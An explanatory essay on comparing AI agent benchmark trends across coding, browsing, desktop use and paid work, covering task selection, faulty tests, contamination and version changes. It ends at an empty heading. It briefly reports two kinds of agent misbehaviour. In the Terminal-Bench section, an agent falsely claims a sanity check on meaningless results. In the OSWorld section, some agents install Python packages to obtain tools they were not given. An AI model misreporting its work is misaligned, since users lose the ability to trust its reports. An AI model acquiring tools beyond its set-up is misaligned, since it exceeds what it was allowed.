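# Do AI benchmarks in coding, browsing, computer use and paid work show one trend, and how to tell

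## The benchmarks in question and three meanings of a consistent trend

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) noted that existing programming benchmarks mostly posed self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. Newer benchmarks set jobs instead, such as repairing a program, finding an obscure fact on the web, filing an expense claim or producing what a client ordered. AI companies publish these results side by side when they release a model, and readers tend to treat the rising scores as a single trend of agents improving at one speed. That interpretation combines three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

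### Terms

An agent is an AI model that acts in several steps through tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands), a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. It gets the result of each step before choosing the next. The model itself only produces text, so other software has to turn the text into actions, return the results, store memory and stop the run after a set number of steps or hours. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the "scaffold".

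Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks on one coding benchmark in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, lists some benchmarks' scores by model and harness. The default view of the SWE-bench leaderboard shows every model in the same small harness, which makes differences in score easier to attribute to the model. The full leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them.

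A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release, but it can still fail most of the tasks in a benchmark. Claude 2 was the leading model when Jimenez and colleagues tested it in 2023, and it resolved 1.96% of their tasks.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves when it gets one attempt at each. The limit matters because extra attempts raise the score without making the system more capable. For example, an agent that solves each task 30% of the time will score about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if it gets credit when any of three independent attempts succeeds.

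The human baseline is the score, or the time taken, of people who attempt the same tasks, and it depends a good deal on who those people are. For *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited computer science students who had not used the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the desktop tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. On a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, a browsing benchmark, the figures were 88% and 35 seconds. An agent that scores above 72% on OSWorld has beaten newcomers to the software but may still do worse than people who use it every day.

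### Four kinds of work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. In one of them, a user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent is given this report and the project's codebase as it stood before the developers fixed the bug. It can edit any of the files, but it does not see the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it; here, the test checks that kernS returns the right expression. Others passed both before and after, and they catch edits that fix the bug but break something else. The agent resolves a task only if all the tests pass, and its score is the share of tasks it resolves.

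The repairs are mostly short. In the original set of 2,294 tasks, from which the 500 come, Jimenez and colleagues counted about 33 changed lines per repair on average, in codebases of some 438,000 lines. The developers whom OpenAI hired to check the tasks judged 196 of the 500 to be less than 15 minutes' work and only 45 to be more than an hour's. (Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.)

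Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of jobs, in principle anything that typed commands can do. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated computing environment and a test script that checks the result. Its launch tasks included building a Linux kernel from source code and fitting two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. The spectrum file gives wavelengths where a chemist would expect wavenumbers. One agent missed this, fitted the peaks in the wrong places, claimed to have done a sanity check and returned meaningless numbers. The label "coding" fits later releases only loosely, because the files that agents hand in for Terminal-Bench 3.0 include formal proofs, music scores and engineering drawings. From version 4.0, the agent has eight hours for each task.

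WebArena and BrowseComp are both well-known browsing benchmarks, but their tasks are so different that a trend on one may not hold on the other. WebArena has 812 tasks on websites that the tester hosts, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. The agent clicks and types to find information or change something, such as an order or a forum post, and a script then checks its answer or the resulting state of the site. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions about information on the open web, with answers that are hard to find and easy to verify. One question asks which two teams played in a football match between 1990 and 1994 that had a Brazilian referee, four yellow cards, two for each side, and four substitutions, one of them for an injury in the first 25 minutes. The agent may search, open pages and try new queries until its budget runs out, and only its short final answer is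 graded. Steel, a company that keeps leaderboards for agents, classifies BrowseComp under research and search, and warns that it is not mainly a test of operating web pages.

OSWorld, the standard benchmark for desktop use, has 369 tasks on a Linux machine. In a typical task, the agent has to fill the background layer of an image with green in the editor GIMP without changing the object layer, which takes about six actions. The agent receives screenshots, in some set-ups with a text list of the windows and buttons, and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It can also declare the task impossible, which is the right answer in 30 cases. When the agent stops, a script checks only the final state of the machine, such as the saved file or a browser setting.

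That last rule affects any comparison between kinds of work. Epoch AI reviewed each OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. If OSWorld and SWE-bench scores rise together, part of the reason may be that both reward writing code.

The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has much longer tasks. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for tasks in the original. In one workflow, the agent submits an expense claim. It has to follow a written guide to an old-fashioned company portal, collect receipts from an email account and charges from a bank site, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The evidence also includes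 an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and the agent can ask a simulated user about it.

Tasks in the new version have about 27 checkpoints on average, which yield two scores. The strict score, which Epoch AI charts, credits a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score averages the share of checkpoints passed. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in the June 2026 paper, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8% from the same runs. The gap between models also depends on the score used. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores (49.5% and 48.9%), but GPT-5.5 trailed by about five points on the strict score (13.0% and 18.2%).

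The last group takes its tasks from work that people are paid for. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. In one task, the model acts as a manufacturing engineer, reads about an awkward cable-spooling step on an assembly line, and must design a jig and make slides presenting it. Professionals from the same field then compare the model's files with a human expert's, without knowing which are which, and choose the better set or call a tie.

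The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in 2025, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the finished job. SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, uses software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that were worth one million dollars in total. In some jobs, the agent writes code, which automated tests then check. In others, it acts as the manager and picks the best of several freelancers' proposals. For each success, the benchmark adds the job's real fee to the agent's notional earnings.

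### The scores are in different units

Nearly all of these results appear as percentages, which makes them look more comparable than they are. A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified means that half of the repairs passed every test. On BrowseComp, it means that half of the answers were right, and on OSWorld, it means that half of the tasks ended with the machine in the required state. On GDPval, where experts compare the model's work with an experienced professional's, an even split of preferences would mean that the two are level. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could earn half of the money by completing a few expensive jobs, or complete most of the jobs and earn less than half.

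A gap in level between two benchmarks does not show that one ability lags behind another. *OSWorld 2.0* cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the repaired version of the original OSWorld, about four times the model's strict score on the new tasks. Both benchmarks test desktop use, and the gap comes from the length and difficulty of the tasks and from the scoring. The same differences could produce a gap of that size between a coding benchmark and a desktop benchmark.

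### Three claims

"The benchmarks show one trend" can mean any of the following:

1. Common rise: the best score to date goes up on every benchmark.
2. Common ranking: models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the others.
3. Common pace: once the scores share a scale, capability grows at the same rate in each kind of task.

An invented example shows how a trend can be consistent in one sense but not in another. Three companies each release a model, six months apart, and all three models are tested on the same three benchmarks.

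| | Software repair | Web research | Desktop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (January) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B (July) | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Model C (the next January) | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| Best score, first to last | 20% → 60% | 20% → 60% | 20% → 30% |
| Growth in the odds of success | ×6 | ×6 | ×1.7 |

The scores show a common rise, since the best score goes up in every column and the newest model beats the oldest on every benchmark. The average over the three benchmarks climbs fairly smoothly, from 20% to 35% to 45%, so a chart of it would look like steady general progress.

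Model B is the best of the three at software repair and the worst at web research, so the models have no common ranking. Somebody who predicted the web results from the repair scores alone would have been badly wrong.

Comparing the pace of improvement requires a common scale. The bottom row uses the odds of success, p/(1−p), where p is the share of tasks solved. A score of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2, six times as high. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), is the logit, and on that scale repair and web research each gained 1.79 while desktop use gained 0.54. The example assumes that an equal gain in logits means an equal gain in capability on all three benchmarks, which would need its own argument for real benchmarks. Under that assumption, capability grew about three times as fast in repair and web research as in desktop use, so there is no common pace.

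The columns also show that neither of the two stronger claims implies the other. Software repair and desktop use rank the models in the same order (B, C, A), but their scores changed at very different rates. Scores on software repair changed at the same rate as those on web research, even though the two rank the models differently.

Common rise is by far the weakest claim. A best score to date cannot fall, so a few years of active development will produce a common rise almost regardless of how the underlying abilities are related. Common ranking can also look stronger than it is, because a sample that runs from the models of 2023 to those of 2026 will have the newest near the top of every list. The order among models of about the same age is better evidence of whether two benchmarks measure the same thing.

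### Which claim a forecast needs

Common rise is enough to rebut the view that agents have improved only at programming, but it can't be used to predict how much they will improve or how soon.

Evaluators need a common ranking across benchmarks to estimate missing scores. New models often come out with a coding score but no comparable desktop score, and estimating one from the other assumes that the two are correlated. Any single index of AI capability relies on the same assumption, because one number per model can replace many scores only to the extent that the benchmarks rank models in the same order.

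A forecast with a date in it needs common pace if it applies a growth rate from one kind of work to another. For example, a forecaster might estimate when agents will be able to handle routine office administration by using the rate of improvement on software tasks, where the data are richer. The two kinds of work don't have to be at the same level today. If desktop work stays a year behind coding, the coding rate still applies and the forecaster only has to add the year. If the lag is widening, the forecast date will be too early, even if the rankings agree perfectly.

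### The steps of the judgement

The order of the steps matters because mistakes made early look like findings later on. In July 2025, for example, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced fixes for more than 300 reported problems in OSWorld, as an upgrade of the existing benchmark. Anyone who draws a single line through scores from before and after risks mistaking some of those fixes for progress in the models. A sensible sequence is:

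1. Choose the benchmarks and the tasks to count, before looking at which of them move together.
2. Build a like-for-like series for each one, with a single benchmark version, a single scoring rule and comparable harnesses.
3. Work out the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, and disregard differences too small to stand out from it.
4. Mark the stretches where scores sit near zero or near the ceiling. A benchmark whose best models crowd near the top no longer separates them (this is saturation), and its flat line says little about capability.
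5. Compare the order of the models from one benchmark to the next, which tests common ranking.
6. Place the benchmarks on one latent capability scale, a numerical scale for the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks that analysts infer from many scores at once, and compare the rates of growth there.
7. Repeat that comparison with human working time as the scale, by asking how long a task, in the hours a skilled person would need for it, a model can complete half of the time.
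8. Ask whether an apparent speeding up or slowing down in any one series is larger than chance would produce.

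## Choosing which benchmarks and tasks to count

Benchmarks are a non-random sample of the work that agents might do. Designers pick tasks that are practical to run and grade, researchers then follow some benchmarks and ignore others, and AI companies decide which results to publish. Even sensible choices can distort the apparent trend.

How much a bias matters depends on whether it affects the level of the scores or their growth rate. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the research judgement of AI systems against human experts, sorts its possible biases this way. If benchmark tasks are easier for agents than real work by a constant margin, the scores are too high but the growth rate may still be right. If the margin widens over time, the growth rate is wrong too.

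### Which tasks get into a benchmark

Most agent benchmarks need tasks that are cheap to run and that a script can check. *TasteVal* deliberately uses tasks that are easy to verify, usually in under ten minutes, and lists this among the reasons its result may overstate ability.

Using tasks that are easy to check may also inflate the growth rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks many times and the developer reinforces the successful attempts, which requires an automatic grader, as a benchmark does. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but it doesn't know whether the gap is constant or growing.

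Designers also select tasks for difficulty. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a benchmark builder recommends first giving a candidate task to a current coding agent to see how far it gets. Some designers go further and keep only the questions that existing models answer wrongly, a method called adversarial filtering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) names HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as language benchmarks built this way.

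Building a benchmark from tasks that one model failed can show progress where there was none. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving any of 1,000 tasks on a given attempt. A designer runs A once and keeps the 500 or so tasks it failed. A's recorded score on the new benchmark is 0% and B's will be about 50%, although A would also get about 50% on a second run. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the false gain would be smaller, but some of it remains whenever the failures were partly bad luck. A trend line should either leave out the model used for filtering or use its score from a new run.

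The order of the models can change as well. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), stronger filters lowered every model's score on tests of language understanding. On two of the datasets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their order. The filter may also lower scores more for models that share a base model with the one used for filtering.

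If designers in every field aim one to two years ahead and guess reasonably well, new benchmarks everywhere will start with low scores and approach their maximum scores at about the same speed. In a slow field, designers would choose tasks closer to what models can already do. Raw percentages would then make progress look equally fast across fields even where the underlying rates differ. Designers often guess wrong, which limits this effect. The developer of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, told Epoch AI that models had already saturated many of its early tasks, which he had meant to be hard.

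*Line Goes Up?* (2025) observes that few benchmarks give a substantive justification for their choice of tasks. *RealSWE* (2026) shows an easy way to check such a choice. It kept 381 of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, then compared them with the 848 it dropped. Agents resolved 53.9% of the kept tasks and 63.0% of the dropped ones, and the kept tasks needed larger changes (134 lines versus 94). The selection therefore lowered the scores. Repeating the comparison with models from several dates would show whether it also changed the growth rate.

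### Which benchmarks people watch

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the suspicion, without measuring it, that benchmarks tend to get attention when top models score poorly on them. This would bias the record, because benchmarks would enter it while scores are low and drop out once scores are high. The charts would then show mostly steep climbs.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and the ones it runs itself must also be easy to run, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). These rules are reasonable for telling current models apart, but they favour benchmarks on which scores can still rise.

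METR also worries that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress within months of publication. Designers have little reason to build a test on which every model will score zero for five years. Fields with slow progress would then have few benchmarks, and a collection of existing ones would overstate both the average rate of improvement and how similar the rates are across fields. This is probably the most serious bias when checking whether fields improve at the same pace, because adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not reduce it.

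### Which results developers publish

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine coding benchmarks in the release documents of three current frontier models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three documents, and five of the nine appear in just one. Anthropic reported seven for Opus 5.5, while OpenAI and Google reported four each.

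A blank in such a table is hard to interpret, because the developer may not have run the benchmark or may have run it and withheld the result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published score on a widely used science test for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that the usual way of announcing models lets companies publish only the benchmarks on which they do well. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

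If companies withhold disappointing results, they are least likely to publish a score that falls from one model to the next. The published results then overstate the rise shared across benchmarks. They also leave out benchmarks that lag, so progress looks more even than it is. Rankings could be distorted in either direction, depending on which models are missing from which benchmark.

Epoch AI tries to offset cherry-picking by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they favor the developer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) says these checks arrive weeks to months after a model's release, so the newest point on a chart is often the one that depends most on the developer's own claims.

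### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested it for 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often, though, rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks with different capability labels as between benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a label. The study left out multi-step tasks to save computing costs, so the result may not hold for agents. It is still a good reason to look at what the tasks require before treating "coding"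 and "desktop use" as separate abilities.

#### OSWorld

An Epoch AI researcher categorised 361 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, leaving out those that need Google Drive, and a colleague reviewed a random sample. The tasks come from the benchmark's designers and from sources such as forums and tutorials, and the reviewers found them representative of what people commonly do on computers. About a third involve several applications. Most take fewer than ten steps (clicks, keystrokes or text entries), and only 5% take more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark multiple-choice exam papers and enter the detailed results in a spreadsheet.

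OSWorld's tasks are small but fairly realistic. However, its score mixes several abilities, including programming, which can replace much of the mouse work in almost half of the tasks. An agent told to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the value above can write a short script, and the grader will accept the result. On the official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface. Some agents that aren't given such tools obtain them anyway. For example, Epoch AI shows Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages to put contact details into a table.

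Agents also have to guess what the instructions mean, so an agent that knows the software perfectly could still fail. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean aligning the box or the text inside it, and some of the boxes belong to groups. One reviewer thought the task was too ambiguous to use, while the other thought a sensible guess would be enough.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. Roughly another 10% rely on live websites. In one of these, the agent looks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the grading script checks for particular elements at exact positions in the page, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible.

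The tasks have changed too. The July 2025 repair changed most of the instructions and grading scripts, and the maintainers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions, so even scores from after the repair are not fully comparable with each other.

The best scores had risen from below 10% to almost 70% by the time of the review, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rise to better computer use. The rise is good evidence that desktop agents improved. To compare desktop skill with coding, an analyst would do better to plot the roughly 55% of tasks that have no coding shortcut as a separate series.

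#### Coding benchmarks

Berndt and colleagues examined what their nine coding benchmarks are meant to measure. They left out FrontierSWE because its announcement didn't contain enough information. They found an explicit statement of the ability being tested for only two of the other eight, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, and inferred it for the remaining six. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work met the acceptance criteria.

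Coding benchmarks test quite different kinds of work. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 tasks in writing tests and 70 in restructuring code. Vibe Code Bench has agents build whole web applications from written specifications. A company that replaces one coding benchmark with another in its release tables may therefore be changing the kind of work tested as well as its difficulty. Passing tests is also weak evidence that an agent can work out requirements, design a system's architecture or review a colleague's code.

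The published data often don't allow a finer analysis. Of the seven benchmarks with public task data, six name the project each task comes from, four state the programming language, and only two give any measure of difficulty. Without a measure of difficulty, a reader can't tell whether a rising score comes from all the tasks or only the easy ones. The study is preliminary. One researcher extracted the labels with help from a language model, and Berndt and colleagues say their concerns do not prove any of the benchmarks invalid.

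### How much paid work the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and mapped a sample of 10,288 onto O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A language model assigned each task to kinds of job and to general skills. When people checked 90 of these assignments, agreement was about 90%.

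The tasks are overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other largely digital fields are underrepresented, so the imbalance isn't only due to leaving out physical jobs. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples fall there. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark designers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

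Coverage of the benchmarks in question varies widely:

| Benchmark | Job domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| OSWorld | 30.4% | 46.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| WebArena | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| GDPval | 47.8% | 58.5% |

SWE-Lancer has the narrowest coverage, although its tasks are jobs with real fees. So a benchmark of paid work is not always broader than an ordinary coding benchmark, and for some purposes SWE-Lancer belongs in the coding family. The percentages also overstate the coverage of the broad benchmarks, because a domain counts as covered if it has a single task. The figure for the Remote Labor Index is based on only nine projects.

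Assigning tasks to occupations takes a good deal of judgement. *OSWorld 2.0* matches each workflow to an occupation group using keyword rules that GPT-5.5 helped write, and gives every match a confidence label. The low-confidence cases are typically generic file handling or formatting, which could belong to several groups.

*ORQA* (2026) notes that GDPval relies on experts to write its tasks, and that repeatedly doing so to cover hundreds of occupations would cost a great deal. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that most benchmarking so far has used narrow tasks such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports. METR says that all the tasks in its main suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Current benchmarks therefore support claims about well-specified pieces of work much better than claims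 about whole jobs.

### A procedure for choosing

**Analysts should choose benchmarks before looking at the scores.** If they pick benchmarks because the scores move together, their selection will create the appearance of one trend. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) shows that choices based on past scores can carry over badly to new agents. One of its methods used past scores to choose a few tasks that would rank agents as the full benchmark does. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.99 on Terminal-Bench (1 means the same order), but it fell as low as 0.48 on another benchmark when the set of agents changed.

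The safeguard is a selection rule that others could apply to get the same list. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the headline benchmarks from five recent release reports and kept those cited in at least two. This removes one-off picks, but the list still depends on what companies choose to publish. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used a fixed table of 64 benchmarks and recorded who produced each benchmark's scores, so readers can repeat the analysis without the developers' own scores.

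**A benchmark set should come with a description of the kinds of tasks it represents.** "Software, web and desktop tasks that take a person under a day and have a checkable result" is a usable description, but "knowledge work" is too broad for any existing set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

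**Cap near-duplicates.** Five benchmarks built from software repairs are not five independent pieces of evidence. *RealSWE* measures how evenly its tasks are spread over software projects with a formula that works equally well for families of benchmarks:

N_eff = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the set that belongs to family i. A set of eight benchmarks, with five in coding and one each in browsing, desktop use and paid work, has shares of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. Its N_eff is about 2.3, so it is only slightly more diverse than a set split equally between two families. With two benchmarks from each family, N_eff would be 4. A simple remedy is to average within each family, then weight the families equally.

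**Leave out one family at a time.** The analyst repeats the whole judgement without coding, then without browsing, and so on, and checks whether the verdict changes. In this invented example, each family has one score at the start of a year and one at the end:

| Family | Start | End | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Web research | 25% | 60% | 1.50 |
| Desktop use | 20% | 55% | 1.59 |
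| Paid work | 10% | 15% | 0.46 |

Suppose the analyst decided in advance to accept a common pace if the largest gain is no more than 1.5 times the smallest. With all four families, the ratio is about 3.4, so the analyst would reject a common pace. The ratio stays above 3 if any one of coding, web research or desktop use is left out. If paid work is left out instead, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the analyst would accept a common pace.

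In this example, three families of benchmarks share a pace and paid work is slower. Whether that refutes a common pace depends on the population of tasks the analyst stated beforehand. If it included paid projects, the analyst has to keep the slow family in the comparison. If nobody had built a benchmark for paid work, the analyst would have found a common pace and had no way to notice the exception.

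Something close to this happened in METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. The horizons for software and reasoning tasks were doubling every two to six months, and those for computer use were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20 months. Self-driving was the only series that didn't come from a benchmark, and without it the remaining fields look much more alike. One case measured by a different method isn't enough to establish that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress, but it is what we would expect to see if people mostly build benchmarks where progress is near.

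## Making scores comparable across versions and test setups

Scores form a like-for-like series only if the tasks, grading, harness, and limits on time and effort stay the same. SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld have each changed at least one of these. Some changes are easy to spot because the maintainers publish a new version number, but others happen under the same name, and an analyst can find them only by examining individual tasks.

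### Faulty tests and training exposure

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, although the benchmark's fixed set of 500 tasks should make the series easy to extend. The decision followed an audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

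The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description doesn't mention. One SymPy task, for instance, describes one bug but tests fixes for three, because SymPy's developers had fixed all three in a single change.

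The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

The second problem was that models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training, which is often called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had introduced it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier.

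Faulty tests mostly affect the level of scores, since every model faces the same tests. Exposure to the benchmark can also affect how fast scores grow, because newer models may have trained on more material about it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points exposure added. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). This suggests exposure may have contributed to the rise, but a model can also guess a hidden requirement without having seen it.

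OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

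The audits found defects in about 16% of all Verified tasks and 27% to 34% of all Pro tasks, so comparing this 30% with the 59.4% would wrongly suggest that Pro has half as many faults.

Some faults in Pro raise scores. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them, even if it passed every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. An analyst therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models fail every broken task.

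OpenAI conducted both audits and competes on these benchmarks. It published enough detail about individual Verified tasks for others to check those examples, but an outside replication of the overall percentages would be useful. An analyst who has results for each task can already drop the broken tasks and recompute every score in the series. Removing the effect of models' exposure to the remaining tasks requires private tasks or tasks written after the models were trained.

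### Revised task sets

Terminal-Bench has had six numbered versions since May 2025:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change | Effect on the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | Start |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated set | New series |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | Join possible |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New task set | New series |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 removed, 19 repaired, more time | Rerun needed |
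| 4.1 | November 2026 | 66 | Mainly grader repairs | Regrade |

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the repairs behind version 2.1. In 16 of the 28 faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. In eight, the time or computing resources were too tight. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

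Repairing a task can change its pass rate substantially. Agents passed polyglot-c-py in 5% of attempts before its repair and in 80% afterwards. The pass rate on another task, overfull-hbox, fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old grader had been accepting wrong output. The five tasks with the largest gains alone raised the average score by about 3.4 points. If a chart plots scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 as one continuous line, readers would mistake those points for improvement in the models.

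The move to version 3.0 had a much larger effect. Terminal-Bench compares six models on 2.1 and 3.0, and their scores fell by between 50 points (Claude Fable 5, from 83.8% to 33.8%) and 61.5 points (Grok 4.5, from 79.3% to 17.8%). Grok also dropped from second of the six to fourth. No single correction can convert one set of scores into the other, so the 3.0 scores have to start a new series.

In version 4.0, the maintainers repaired some tasks and removed eight. Terminal-Bench lists the reasons for the removals: two tasks were saturated (all the latest models solve them five times out of five), models refused two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

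Removing solved tasks from a benchmark lowers later scores. Suppose a model solves 25 of 74 tasks, or 33.8%. If a revision removes two of those 25, the same model solves 23 of 72, or 31.9%. In general, removing k solved tasks from a set of N lowers a score p by k(1 − p)/(N − k). These small losses add up over revisions, so a benchmark that regularly removes solved tasks could show flat scores while models improve.

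In this case most scores rose anyway. Fable 5 went from 33.8% to 44.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.1% to 23.6%, although Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. Version 4.0 also gave agents more time, memory and processing power. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, explains that agents had failed some 3.0 tasks only because these limits were too low for the work. The overall scores don't separate the effects of removals, repairs and higher limits.

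### Changed scoring

OSWorld 2.0's strict score counts only perfect results, while its partial score also gives credit for incomplete work. Neither score can be calculated from the other without the results for each task. An agent that completes 22 of the 108 tasks perfectly and earns no credit on the other 86 scores 20.4% on both measures. An agent that earns 60% of the credit on every task scores 0% on the strict measure and 60% on the partial one.

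Comparing a partial score with a strict one can make a rise look like a fall. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in June 2026, but its strict score was 20.6%. Claude Opus 5, the leading entry later listed in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, has a strict score of 44.3%, which is below Opus 4.8's partial score but more than double its strict score. Even when comparing the strict scores, readers need to check that both runs had the same step limit, which was 500 for Opus 5.

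The July 2025 repair of OSWorld was labelled "Verified", but Epoch AI notes that the label never caught on and people still call the benchmark OSWorld. If a source reports an OSWorld score without a date or release identifier, the score could be from either version.

Another setting in OSWorld 2.0 is the language model that simulates the user, whom the agent can question. A different simulated user might give more helpful answers and raise the score without any change to the agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested an agent system on the benchmark, used qwen3.7-plus for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. The system also had a command line, whereas the main official baselines typically worked only through the graphical interface.

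### Changed harness and effort

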